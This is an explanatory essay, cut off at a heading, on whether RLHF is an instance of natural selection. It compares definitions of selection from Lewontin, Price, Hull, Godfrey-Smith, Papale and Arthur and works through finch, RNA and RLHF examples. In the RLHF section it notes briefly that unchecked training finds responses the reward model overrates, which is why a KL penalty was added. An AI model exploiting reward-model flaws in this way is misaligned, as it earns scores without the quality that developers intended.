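# Is selection-like optimisation the same process as natural selection? RLHF as the test case

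## Natural selection, RLHF and the question of whether they are one process

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because its members differ in heritable traits that affect survival or reproduction. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea in 1858, and biologists still use it to explain how living things become suited to their surroundings without a designer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models, especially the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model produces responses to a prompt, a second model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

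Natural selection and RLHF are alike in broad outline, since in both, variants face a test and those that do well become more common. The same outline fits many other processes, from pigeon breeding to a computer search for a better aircraft wing. A general name for them is selection-like optimisation, which means any process that improves something by favouring variants that score well, whether or not it is natural selection. RLHF is a useful test case because people built it and can state each of its steps exactly.

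### Natural selection

In a simple hypothetical case, an island has 100 finches, 50 with small beaks and 50 with large ones. A drought leaves mostly big, hard seeds, which are much easier to crack with a large beak. Ten small-beaked birds and 30 large-beaked birds survive. The share of birds with large beaks has risen from 50% to 75%, although no bird's beak has changed.

Whether the drought changes beak sizes in the next generation depends on inheritance. If chicks inherit their parents' beak size and all the survivors breed equally well, the next generation is also 75% large-beaked, and a second drought of the same kind would raise the figure to 90%. If a chick's beak size were a matter of chance, half the next generation would have small beaks again.

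The biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant watched something close to this on Daphne Major, in the Galápagos, where a drought in 1977 cut the number of medium ground finches from about 1,400 to a few hundred. The Open University's *Natural selection in Darwin's finches* gives an average beak size of 9.2 mm before the drought, 9.9 mm among the adults that survived it, and about 9.7 mm once the population had recovered and was breeding again. The survivors' average was 0.7 mm above the old one and the later population's was 0.5 mm above it, so roughly 70% of the difference carried over. The drought changed how common each beak size was in a population that already varied.

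The drought of 1985–86 favoured small beaks, though less strongly than the earlier drought had favoured large ones, because small seeds had become plentiful in the meantime (Grant and Grant, 2005, *Population Biology and Speciation*). A third drought, in 1988–89, had no selective effect. A variant's fitness, meaning how much it contributes to the next round relative to the other variants, therefore always depends on the environment.

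The standard short statement of what natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential reproduction: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Inheritance: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations.

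The list specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance need not be genetic. It also doesn't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Lewontin concluded that "any entities in nature" with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and applied the conditions to molecules, cell parts, antibody-producing cells and whole populations.

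The RNA molecules are the best illustration because they were not alive. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which copied faster. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. If the two started in equal numbers and grew unchecked at those rates for 41 minutes, the original would double 10 times and the mutant 20.5 times, so the mutant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so neither had an advantage. Lewontin counted this process as natural selection outright.

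Lewontin's summary of the conditions for evolution by natural selection is perhaps the most commonly cited, according to Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), but it has rivals and known counterexamples. Philosophers try to get such conditions right because a correct statement would settle which phenomena Darwin's theory can explain beyond those he had in mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. RLHF is now a candidate for such an explanation.

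### How RLHF works

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces a response by drawing tokens one after another according to these probabilities. The weights therefore determine how probable each possible response to a prompt is, and researchers call these response probabilities the model's policy.

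Training changes the weights by gradient descent. In a network with only two weights, for example, calculus might show that raising the first would lower the error at a rate of 2 units per unit of change, and raising the second would increase it at a rate of 0.5. These rates give the slope for each weight. Gradient descent moves both weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, in proportion to their slopes. With a step size of 0.01, the first goes up by 0.02, the second goes down by 0.005, and the error should fall by about 0.04. The computer then recalculates the slopes and takes another step. Real networks have billions of weights, but a single calculation running backwards through the network gives all the slopes at once. Basic gradient descent adjusts one set of weights and involves no rival networks.

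The first stage of training, pretraining, uses gradient descent to make the network better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model has learned a great deal but does not behave like an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes prompting a large pretrained model with an unfinished sentence about who was the US president in 2006. The model gave the right name but continued with text about governors, gambling law and calendar trivia, as a web page might. A model with further training gave only a two-sentence answer.

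RLHF is one part of that further training. Most accounts of it start from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its pretrained GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgement. They first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which gave the later stages a reasonable starting point.

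Next came the comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts a contractor saw between four and nine responses and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the data accumulated quickly. OpenAI then fitted a reward model to them: another neural network, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Fitting means adjusting that network until its numbers predict the human choices according to the rule

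probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

If the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction because only the difference counts. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that people therefore do not have to give consistent absolute marks. It also explains that a reward model is needed because human ratings are slow, expensive and inconsistent. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so the reward model was an estimate of fairly noisy preferences.

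The reinforcement learning proper used another 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Suppose that four responses to one prompt score 3, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 1. Each response's advantage, its distance above or below the average reward for that prompt, is then +2, 0, 0 and −2. For each response the computer calculates which small change to the weights would make that response more probable, and multiplies the change by the advantage. The step therefore pushes the weights towards the first response and equally hard away from the last. The two middling responses contribute nothing to it, though their probabilities may well shift anyway, because every response depends on the same weights. This is gradient descent again, with higher reward as the aim in place of lower error. (OpenAI's algorithm,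 called PPO, estimates the average with an extra network and limits the size of each step.)

Left to run, this procedure finds responses that the reward model overrates. InstructGPT's training therefore included a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from the model that training started from. What the procedure maximises, on average over responses, is

reward − β × ln(new probability of the response / starting probability),

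where β sets how heavy the cost is. Take β = 0.1 and a response whose probability has risen from 1% to 10%. The ratio is 10, its natural logarithm is about 2.3, and the response loses 0.23 from its score. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. A smaller one lets it go further in pursuit of reward, including reward that the reward model should not have given. OpenAI's team also found that the method did what they wanted on the whole: people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

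Companies have since changed where the scores come from. A language model often replaces the human judge, sometimes grading against a rubric written for the particular prompt. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer. Lambert and colleagues named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model. Lambert says that RLHF is now one component in a longer sequence of training rounds, and that reinforcement learning of all kinds takes a growing share of the computing power. All of these methods still work by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the weights.

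### How selection spread beyond organisms

The idea that selection might act on things other than plants and animals is nearly as old as the theory of natural selection. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin quoted the philologist Max Müller on a struggle for life among words, in which shorter and easier forms tend to win. Darwin thought that novelty also helped a word succeed, and concluded that the "preservation of certain favoured words in the struggle for existence is natural selection". He treated the competition among words as natural selection itself, where a more cautious writer would have said only that the two were similar. He did not explain in the passage what would count as a word's offspring, and people who later tried to extend the theory have had to define offspring for their own cases or explain why they don't need to.

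In 1880 the psychologist and philosopher William James distinguished the causes that first produce a peculiarity in an animal from the causes that preserve it, and credited Darwin with seeing that the two have nothing to do with each other. A coming drought, for example, does not cause one finch to grow a larger beak than another. Such variation is blind, meaning that it arises without regard to what would help. *Darwin Machines, Universal Darwinism* (1996), a notebook that quotes James's remark, lists blindness as a requirement of Darwinian evolution, alongside reproduction, variation and heredity. Lewontin's three conditions do not include it. Which list is right matters a good deal for RLHF, because gradient descent calculates its direction in advance.

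In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell made blindness central to a general theory of creative thought and the growth of knowledge, which he proposed work by "blind variation and selective retention". People produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, and keep those that do. More than half a century later, researchers still disagreed about whether he was right. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suspected that the disagreement persisted because neither side had properly defined "blindness" or "creativity". He proposed describing each idea by its initial probability of occurring, its eventual usefulness, and how much the thinker already knew about that usefulness. This makes it possible to measure degrees of blindness, which is a helpful precedent for RLHF, where the probability of each response is available as a number.

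Richard Dawkins gave the project its usual name in a 1983 paper, "Universal Darwinism". Dawkins argued that only Darwinian selection can, even in principle, explain adaptive complexity, meaning intricate structures that suit what they do. Any life on other planets would therefore have evolved by natural selection too, whatever it was made of. In a later talk, Edge's *This Is My Vision of "Life"*, Dawkins based the point on replicators, arguing that coded information that can get itself copied could become the basis for selection wherever it arises. Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* extended the argument beyond biology, to other cases where something fits its circumstances so well that the fit needs explaining.

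Trained neural networks are a difficult case for a claim as strong as Dawkins's. They contain intricate structure that suits their tasks. Either the training that produced this structure is a kind of Darwinian selection, or the structure ultimately derives from the evolved humans who designed the training, or Darwinian selection is not the only possible source. *Universal Darwinism*, a talk abstract from the Cambridge Philosophical Society, discusses machine learning for this reason and defends the weaker thesis that adaptation always required some interplay of variation and selection at some point in the adapted system's history. A trained network could meet this condition even if its training is not natural selection, because its history includes the evolution of humans.

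In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described natural selection as a substrate-neutral algorithm, the formulation people most often use when discussing software. An algorithm is a procedure whose result depends on its steps and not on what carries them out. Long division, for example, is the same procedure in pencil, in chalk or on a chip. If natural selection is also such a procedure, the fact that RLHF runs on silicon is no reason to exclude it. But this doesn't show that RLHF is natural selection, because different procedures, such as multiplication and long division, can run on the same chip. Whether RLHF is natural selection depends on whether it carries out the same steps.

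Recent papers that examine the question reach different answers. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) proposes a formal equivalence between reinforcement learning and a basic principle of evolutionary theory, then more loosely describes gradient descent as "conceptually analogous" to evolutionary selection. The analogy is a different kind of claim, which neither follows from the equivalence nor supports it. *AGAR* (2026), a paper about evolving computer programs with the help of language models, sharply distinguishes evolutionary search from reinforcement learning by how each assigns credit. Evolutionary search does so by survival, keeping programs that do well and discarding those that do badly, while reinforcement learning does so by attribution, tracing a reward back to the earlier choices that led to it.

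Part of that contrast is weaker for RLHF than for, say, a robot learning to walk. RLHF usually treats a whole response as one action with one reward, as Lambert explains, so credit does not have to be traced back through a long series of situations. But training still attributes reward to individual weights, and this has no obvious counterpart in the finches.

### Three possible verdicts

Fire illustrates three ways in which two processes can be related. Burning wood and burning natural gas are the same process in different materials. Rusting and burning are different processes, but chemists class both as oxidation. A rumour that spreads like wildfire resembles fire only in how it spreads.

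RLHF might be an instance of natural selection, a sibling of it, or only analogous to it. If it is an instance, with responses or weights varying as beaks do in finches, then whatever follows from the definition of natural selection holds for RLHF without further argument. If the two are siblings, meaning different members of a wider family of processes, only what is true of the whole family carries over. The family would then need a definition narrower than "things that get better through feedback", which would include thermostats. If RLHF is a different process that resembles natural selection only in some respects, evolutionary biology could still be a source of hypotheses about trained models, but each hypothesis would need its own evidence.

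Whether RLHF and natural selection are the same process may depend on whether we treat responses, weights or whole models as the things that vary.

The order of the steps matters because it is easy to pick a definition that gives the answer one already favours. The definition of natural selection therefore comes first, followed by a standard for calling two processes the same. Both should be tested on better-understood cases, such as antibodies, learned habits, culture and digital organisms, before anyone applies them to a disputed one. One can then look for a population in RLHF, compare RLHF's equations with those of evolutionary biology, and ask which experiments would distinguish selecting among existing variants from redirecting a single system. Whole models, which companies copy, retrain and discard, need a separate judgement. Inferences about what a trained model's traits are for, or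 what goals it has, depend on the verdict, so they come last.

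## Choosing a definition of natural selection

Lists of conditions like Lewontin's three run into trouble with even simple biological cases, so they may not be precise enough to apply directly to RLHF. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of cell that reproduce by splitting in two, one of which does so faster because its metabolism is more efficient. Suppose type A splits every day and type B every two days. Every cell has exactly two offspring, so the two types have equal fitness under a definition that compares numbers of offspring. After four days, however, one A cell has become 16 and one B cell has become 4.

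In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, disease kills more of one type than of another and no individuals reproduce. Finches in a drought are in this position until the next breeding season. Some definitions count such culling as natural selection, while others, with which Godfrey-Smith largely agrees, count it as only part of the process.

Small repairs can deal with these cases, but the rival definitions also differ on more basic matters: whether natural selection needs a population, whether its members have to reproduce, whether offspring must resemble particular parents, and whether variation must be blind. RLHF is hard to classify on all four, so whether it counts as natural selection depends on the definition. Human involvement matters less. Godfrey-Smith points out that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, so a company's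 deciding what to reward is a poor reason to exclude RLHF.

### Definitions of selection in general

The widest definition comes from the geneticist George Price, who wanted one notion to cover everything from evolution to choosing a book. In *The Nature of Selection* (1995), written around 1971 and published after his death, Price started from a mismatch between two uses of the word "selection". Selecting usually means picking a subset, as when a cook takes seven good apples out of twelve. Darwin's use is different, because offspring are new individuals, not a subset of their parents. Price's definition covers both uses by pairing each item before selection with whatever corresponds to it afterwards. A rejected apple corresponds to an empty package, and a hen corresponds to the genes she passes on.

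In Price's main illustration, one flask holds 100 grams of a 10% solution and another holds 100 grams of a 30% solution, so the average strength is 20%. Somebody pours 20 grams from the weak flask into one beaker and 80 grams from the strong flask into another. The average strength in the beakers is 26%, although neither solution has changed. Price defines selection as producing a corresponding set in which the amounts are "non-randomly related" to some property of the originals, so picking eggs at random doesn't count as selection.

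Price's definition includes trial-and-error learning, the growth of pure crystals at the expense of impure ones, the rise of Rome, and even Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*, because the composer wrote different amounts of music about different pictures. RLHF easily qualifies too. Price allowed probabilities to serve as amounts, so we can match each possible response before a training step with the same response afterwards and compare their probabilities. The step counts as selection if the responses with higher rewards have become more probable.

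Even a suite of piano pieces meets Price's definition of selection, so we learn very little about evolution by showing that a process meets it. Price wanted a broad definition, though, and he did not claim that all selection is natural selection. He compared his definition to the engineers' definition of information, which made a general theory of communication possible because it ignores what messages mean.

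Darden and Cain (1989), in *Selection Type Theories*, proposed a narrower definition that includes causes. Their standard example is the peppered moth. Some moths are dark and some are light, and birds hunt them among trees darkened by soot. Because of the soot, being dark causes a moth to benefit and being light causes it to suffer. A typical selection process needs individuals that vary in some property, and an environment in which a critical factor makes that property matter. Differences in how the individuals interact with the environment are not enough. A toad with a longer tongue can catch insects further away, but if there are plenty of insects for every toad, the longer tongue gives it no benefit.

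Darden and Cain allow that the winners may have more offspring but do not require it. They mention that one might call a theory without reproduction an "election" theory. They suggest "reproduction or amplification or reinforcement" as the longer-term effect, to cover antibodies and a proposed theory of brain function as well as evolution. They keep the name natural selection for the evolutionary case and treat the others as theories of the same type, so RLHF would be the same type of process as natural selection but not an instance of it. The weak point is the word "benefit", which they concede is vague. They keep it because the kind of benefit can then differ from case to case, but this also makes it easier to include a process that has little else in common with the moths.

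They do exclude what they call instructive theories. In an instructive process, the environment supplies directions for building the suitable form, and there are no existing variants to choose from. One example is the template theory of antibodies, from 1940, in which an invading substance was supposed to act as a mould for the antibody. Later discoveries about how cells make proteins disproved it. In the theory that replaced it, the body already has cells with many different antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies happen to fit the invader multiply.

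The same contrast separates two stages of InstructGPT's training. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' answers, each answer served as a template. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model produced responses before the reward model scored them, and the scores did not include a better response to copy. The responses therefore look like a stock of variants. The weights look less like a stock of variants, because there is only one set and each training step adjusts it in a calculated direction.

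### What natural selection has to copy

Many biologists and philosophers think the general definitions leave out the main feature of natural selection, that selected variants leave descendants. The philosopher David Hull included this in his definition by distinguishing two roles. A replicator, such as a gene, passes on its structure directly. An interactor, such as the deer carrying that gene, interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that affects which replicators get copied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), Hull defined selection as a process in which the "differential extinction and proliferation of interactors" causes the differential perpetuation of the replicators that produced them.

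One thing can play both roles, as Spiegelman's RNA molecules did. The definition doesn't require genes or living material, and Hull, Langman and Glenn later applied it to antibodies and learned behaviour. But it excludes Price's flasks, as well as culling in which the survivors never reproduce.

Godfrey-Smith objects that natural selection requires only that offspring be more like their parents than like other members of the parents' generation, not that they be faithful copies. Tall people tend to have tall children, which is enough for height to evolve even though no child is a copy of either parent. We should also be able to say that selection is happening without first describing sexual reproduction as the copying of genes.

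Nanay (2011), in *Replication without replicators*, replies that Hull's account can be kept if replication means copying a property rather than an entity. A chick may then have a copy of its parent's large beak without being a copy of its parent. This handles the finch case but makes Hull's definition much less strict. The change matters for RLHF because training copies no individual response but does make new responses with some of the same properties more likely. Whether that counts as copying a property is open to argument.

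Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from reproduction instead. In this account, a Darwinian population is a collection of causally connected individuals that vary. The variation leads to differences in how much or how quickly they reproduce, and offspring inherit it to some extent because of what their parents contribute. "How quickly" takes care of the fast-dividing cells. Many collections meet this minimum only barely, so the account adds features that come in degrees:

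- Fidelity of inheritance is how closely offspring resemble their parents. For beak size on Daphne Major it was fairly high.
- Abundance of variation is how much the members differ.
- Competition is the extent to which one member's reproductive success reduces another's.
- Continuity is whether similar variants have similar success. A slightly larger beak cracks slightly harder seeds, but an ordinary bicycle lock with one wrong digit is as firmly shut as one with four.
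- Dependence on intrinsic traits is how far success depends on what a member is like, for example the length of its limbs, as opposed to outside events such as a lightning strike.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* describes the result as a family of processes that runs from "paradigm cases" to "marginal cases". Selection can explain why one existing trait became more common than another even in a marginal case, but in a paradigm case it can also help explain where new traits came from, because as a trait spreads, later mutations have more carriers to occur in. If a useful further mutation occurs in one carrier per million, it will probably take thousands of generations to appear among 100 carriers, but will appear about once per generation among a million.

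Godfrey-Smith admits that the list is incomplete, and the features may not all matter equally. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends the view that reproductive competition is a core attribute, and argues that the account still lacks another core attribute. RLHF seems to score very high on competition, since the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to 100%, so one response can gain probability only if others lose it. But it's not clear that a response reproduces by gaining probability.

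A graded account is more informative than a yes-or-no label because the grades indicate which explanations to expect from a case. The account still has one firm requirement, which is that something must reproduce. Godfrey-Smith interprets reproduction generously. For example, he counts prions, which are misfolded proteins that make normal proteins misfold in the same way, as reproducing even though the old prion passes on its shape but no material. So RLHF can qualify only if something in it at least plays the role of a parent.

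Natural selection does not require blind variation. Godfrey-Smith holds that Darwinian evolution can work on variation that is biased towards improvement, although selection may then explain less of the outcome. Anyone who accepts this cannot exclude RLHF from natural selection just because its training steps have a calculated direction.

### Selection without reproduction

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard thinks that requiring reproduction, even in a broad sense, is too strict. His main example is the quaking aspen, which can send up new trunks from a shared root system until a single organism looks like a forest. An aspen may do better by lasting and growing than by producing separate offspring. Bouchard therefore measures evolutionary success by how well a lineage persists, and treats reproduction as one way of persisting.

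Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, sympathises with this but finds two problems. If nothing replaces the members that die, the population dies out, usually before useful changes can accumulate. Selection can then explain which members disappeared first but not how a new adaptation arose. If new trunks replace old ones and resemble the trunks they grew from, the trunks are reproducing after all. Bourrat, in *From survivors to replicators*, uses computer models to show that selection can occur in a population without reproduction or heredity, and that reproduction and heredity can evolve there as adaptations. But even in Bourrat's account, adaptations usually need some reproduction to build up.

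W. Ford Doolittle and his collaborators apply persistence to whole processes, under the slogan "it's the song, not the singer". The modern nitrogen cycle, for example, has lasted about 2.7 billion years while the species that carry out its steps have changed. *Towards a More General Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection* (Papale and Doolittle, 2024) draws on Hull's framework to extend Darwinian explanations further.

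Papale's own definition requires both variation that affects fitness and "memory", a correlation between the make-up of a population at one time and its make-up later. For selection to produce adaptations, the population must also regenerate, meaning that some process keeps up its numbers. None of these conditions depends on which individual descended from which.

A thought experiment by Mathieu Charbonneau shows how far this departs from the usual view. A researcher makes artificial bacteria that cannot reproduce, exposes them to a poison and records what share of the survivors belongs to each type. The researcher then makes a new batch in those proportions. Suppose half of the first batch is resistant, and 60% of the resistant bacteria survive but only 20% of the others. The second batch will be 75% resistant and the third 90%, exactly as in the example of the finches and the two droughts,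 even though no bacterium has a parent.

RLHF is more like this experiment than like the finches. The computer scores a batch of responses, uses the scores to update the weights, and discards the responses. The next batch comes from the updated weights, much as the new bacteria come from the researcher's record.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, deny that the artificial bacteria undergo natural selection in the full sense, the kind that can build complex adaptations. They accept that organisms can evolve under human control, including in laboratories, as pigeons and gut bacteria do. But new pigeons come from old pigeons, whereas each batch of artificial bacteria has no evolutionary connection with the one before. The researcher also does everything that keeps the process going. Zhang and Li compare calling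 this natural selection in the full sense to calling somebody a good swimmer when people underwater are moving her arms and legs.

They also argue that Papale's definition wrongly excludes ordinary cases. If black animals have three offspring each and white ones have one, a population can go from 50% black to 75% black in a generation. Papale's measure treats more similar states as stronger memory, and these two states differ a good deal, so the population has weak memory. A better wording could probably fix this, for instance by defining memory as keeping the changes that selection has made.

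The argument about descent is harder to answer, and much of the case for calling RLHF natural selection depends on it. Responses may meet the definition if it requires only a record of past success, but not if each batch must descend from the one before. Zhang and Li confine their conclusion to biology, so it does not by itself exclude RLHF. But they find no convincing example in nature of natural selection without reproduction, so they put the burden of proof on those who want to drop that requirement. RLHF cannot serve as the missing example, because whether it is natural selection is the point in dispute.

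### Cumulative selection in a single system

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives up the population as well, but does not stretch the term natural selection to fit. The paper leaves that name to reproducing populations and proposes a wider category, cumulative selection, with natural selection as one kind. A system belongs to the category if it meets three conditions:

1. Variation: its features vary randomly over time.
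2. Differential persistence: some of its states last longer than others.
3. Memory: how long the present state lasts is similar to how long recent states lasted.

A change that makes the system less stable soon gives way to another change, while a change that makes it more stable tends to stay. The system therefore spends most of its time in long-lasting states.

Arthur's main example adapts one that Dawkins used in 1986. A lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each, and opens at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. It has about 3.5 × 10^32 possible settings. Trying one random setting per second, a person would need about 10^25 years on average to open it, roughly a quadrillion times the age of the universe.

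Now suppose that a wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter. In the slowest case, the wheels have to be fixed in order from left to right. Each then takes 26 tries on average, so the phrase takes about 23 × 26 = 598 seconds, or ten minutes. If the wheels can be fixed in any order, all the unfixed wheels spin at once, and Arthur's approximation gives (ln 23 + 0.58) × 26, or about 97 seconds.

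The any-order version of the lock meets the conditions even though there is only one lock and it never reproduces. The chance that at least one wrong letter comes right in the next second is 54% with 20 letters wrong and 18% with five wrong, so a setting with more right letters tends to last longer. The fixed wheels provide the memory. If they sometimes worked loose and spun again, the lock would lose its progress. By Arthur's formula, the lock can tolerate about one such slip per wheel in 550 tries, and far above that rate the search becomes effectively random.

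Some processes that look similar fail the test. A cylinder fitted with finer and finer meshes sorts beads by size in stages, and only the smallest reach the bottom. But no bead changes and no new ones appear, so the process fails the first condition. By the same reasoning, a drought that kills finches only sorts them until the birds breed and new variation arises. Random guessing at the lock fails for a different reason, because nothing one guess gets right is carried over to the next.

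One objection is that the lock has its answer built in, whereas evolution has no target. Arthur replies that the lock is a simplified way of asking how long a complex result would take to arise, and does not imply that evolution aims at anything. The built-in answer is no problem for a comparison with RLHF, which also has a built-in standard, the reward model. The philosopher Elliott Sober and others hold that selection requires a population by definition. Arthur answers that one can select a frequency on a single radio. This example better supports using the word "selection" for such cases than grouping them with selection in populations.

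The category may also be too wide. Arthur includes Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where black daisies warm the surface, white daisies cool it, and the balance between them keeps the temperature steady. A heated room with a thermostat seems to qualify on the same grounds. Draughts make its temperature vary at random, temperatures far from the setting do not last, and each temperature is close to the one before. If so, we would learn little about what RLHF and natural selection share by putting both in this category.

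### Whether gradient descent is cumulative selection

Arthur applies the conditions to stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent for neural networks, in which each step uses a random sample of the training data. The network is the system and its weights are the features. According to the paper, the random samples produce random variation in the weights. Weights change more slowly near their best values, where the slopes are gentler, so those values last longer. A small step size keeps each state close to the previous one. Arthur concludes that the method performs cumulative selection on the weights. It is not natural selection in the ordinary sense, because there is only one network and it does not reproduce.

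The variation is probably not random in the required sense. For example, a network might have a single weight, now at 0, and two training examples, one that fits best with the weight at 4 and one that fits best with it at 6. If the error is half the squared distance and the step size is 0.1, a step based on the first example raises the weight by 0.4 and a step based on the second raises it by 0.6. Which step comes next is random, but both raise the weight. The direction is random only when the weight is around 5, the best compromise. At 5, the two possible steps are −0.1 and +0.1.

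The lock improves by keeping the right letters as its wheels turn at random, whereas gradient descent keeps every step, including those that turn out badly, and improves because of the direction of the steps. Arthur acknowledges the bias but thinks that allowing biased search does little harm, and compares it to selective breeding. The comparison is loose, because a pigeon breeder chooses which birds mate but does not calculate which mutations their chicks should have. Dropping "randomly" from the first condition would put the lock and gradient descent in the same category, even though they improve by different means. The paper includes the example "mostly to stimulate ideas".

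A small gradient also doesn't always indicate a better state. Suppose the error for a single weight w is (w² − 1)², which has low points at −1 and 1 and a hump between them at 0. The slope, 4w(w² − 1), is zero at all three points, even though the error is higher at the hump.

| Weight | Error | Size of slope | Step, if the step size is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.0040 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.0068 |

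The error is 27 times as large at 0.1 as at 0.9, but the weight moves more slowly at 0.1, and it would not move at all at exactly 0. Engineers also often reduce the step size as training goes on, which makes the weights last longer regardless of how good they are.

The same difficulty arises in Arthur's treatment of finches. If large beaks have a small advantage s, their share p of the population grows by s × p × (1 − p) per generation. With s = 0.1, the share grows by about 0.1 percentage points per generation whether it stands at 1% or 99%. The two populations are equally persistent, although almost all the birds have large beaks in one and almost none do in the other. Persistence depends on how common a trait already is as well as on its fitness, so it cannot simply replace fitness in the definition.

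Stochastic gradient descent therefore fits Arthur's description only in part. Near a smooth minimum, good weights last longer, so the method fits the description if directed steps count as variation. Elsewhere, weights may last only because the slope is flat. A method that made random changes to the weights and kept only those that raised the score would fit much better. The responses that the model samples during RLHF do vary randomly, but Arthur's argument is about the weights.

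### The definitions compared

Godfrey-Smith's minimal definition is the best one for deciding whether RLHF is natural selection itself. It stays close to what biologists study but allows any material, directed variation, and human choice of what succeeds, so none of these can disqualify RLHF. Papale's definition is worth trying too, because whether a case that meets one definition also meets the other depends on whether a record can replace descent. The definitions from Price, from Darden and Cain, and from Arthur are better understood as proposals for a wider family that might include both RLHF and natural selection. Darden and Cain's is the most informative of these, since it requires variants to exist before the environment acts on them.

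| Definition | Population | Reproduction | Inheritance | Blind variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewontin | Yes | Yes | Parents and offspring correlate in fitness | No |
| Price | A set of items | No | No, only a correspondence between earlier and later items | No |
| Hull | Yes | Yes, as replication | Replicators pass on their structure directly | No |
| Darden and Cain | A set of varying individuals | No, amplification or reinforcement will do | Not in every case | No, but variants must exist beforehand |
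| Godfrey-Smith | Yes | Yes, in a broad sense | Offspring resemble parents to some degree | No |
| Bouchard | A lineage or a whole with varying parts | No, persistence will do | Continuity of the lineage | No |
| Papale | Yes | No, but adaptation needs regeneration | Memory in the population as a whole | No |
| Arthur | No | No | Memory in the system | Yes, but relaxed for gradient descent |

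## Choosing a standard for calling two processes the same

People who agree on a definition of natural selection can still disagree about whether a process meets it, because they may differ over how alike two things must be to count as the same. Godfrey-Smith counts prions as reproducing, for example, but anyone who thinks that reproduction has to involve a transfer of material would exclude them. At least three standards of sameness are in use:

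- Same mathematics: one equation describes both processes.
- Same causal organisation: the two processes have corresponding parts, which affect one another in corresponding ways.
- Same kind: people can rely on what they learn from one process when they turn to the other.

### Pendulums and circuits

A pendulum and an electrical circuit can share an equation although they work by different causes. The circuit needs only a coil of wire and a capacitor, which is a pair of metal plates with a gap between them. If the plates start with opposite charges, a current flows through the coil until the charges have changed places, and then flows back. For small swings of the pendulum, the equations are

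acceleration of the angle = −(g / l) × angle

acceleration of the charge = −(1 / LC) × charge

where g is the strength of gravity, l the pendulum's length, L the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance of the plates. A full swing takes 2π√(l/g) seconds and a full cycle of the circuit takes 2π√(LC). A pendulum one metre long therefore takes 2.0 seconds, and so does a circuit with an inductance of 1 henry and a capacitance of 0.102 farads. Teachers find such pairs useful. LibreTexts' *Analogies* explains a circuit by comparing it with a weight on a spring, because most students already have a feel for the weight.

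On the Moon, the same pendulum would take 4.9 seconds, but the circuit would still take 2.0, because gravity doesn't affect it. The equation also describes the pendulum accurately only when the swings are small. If the pendulum starts from horizontal, a full swing takes 18% longer, whereas the period of an ideal circuit doesn't change with the size of the charge. Neither difference can be predicted from the shared equation alone.

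The philosopher Mary Hesse called this kind of resemblance a formal analogy. In a material analogy, the corresponding parts are also alike in themselves. Hesse's example was sound and light, where an echo corresponds to a reflection, loudness to brightness and pitch to colour. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she thought that in fruitful scientific analogies, causal relations also connect the parts within each domain. Inferences from such analogies can still fail. Nineteenth-century physicists expected light to need a medium, as sound needs air, but it doesn't.

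Gentner's definition in *Analogy* (2025) is closer to Hesse's formal kind of analogy, since it requires the same system of relations but not similar elements. On either account, an analogy can suggest a conclusion without proving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) attributes this limit to analogical arguments generally.

Selection has its own pendulums and circuits. Charbonneau's artificial bacteria follow the same numbers as the finches, but only the finches breed.

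### When one case is a guide to the next

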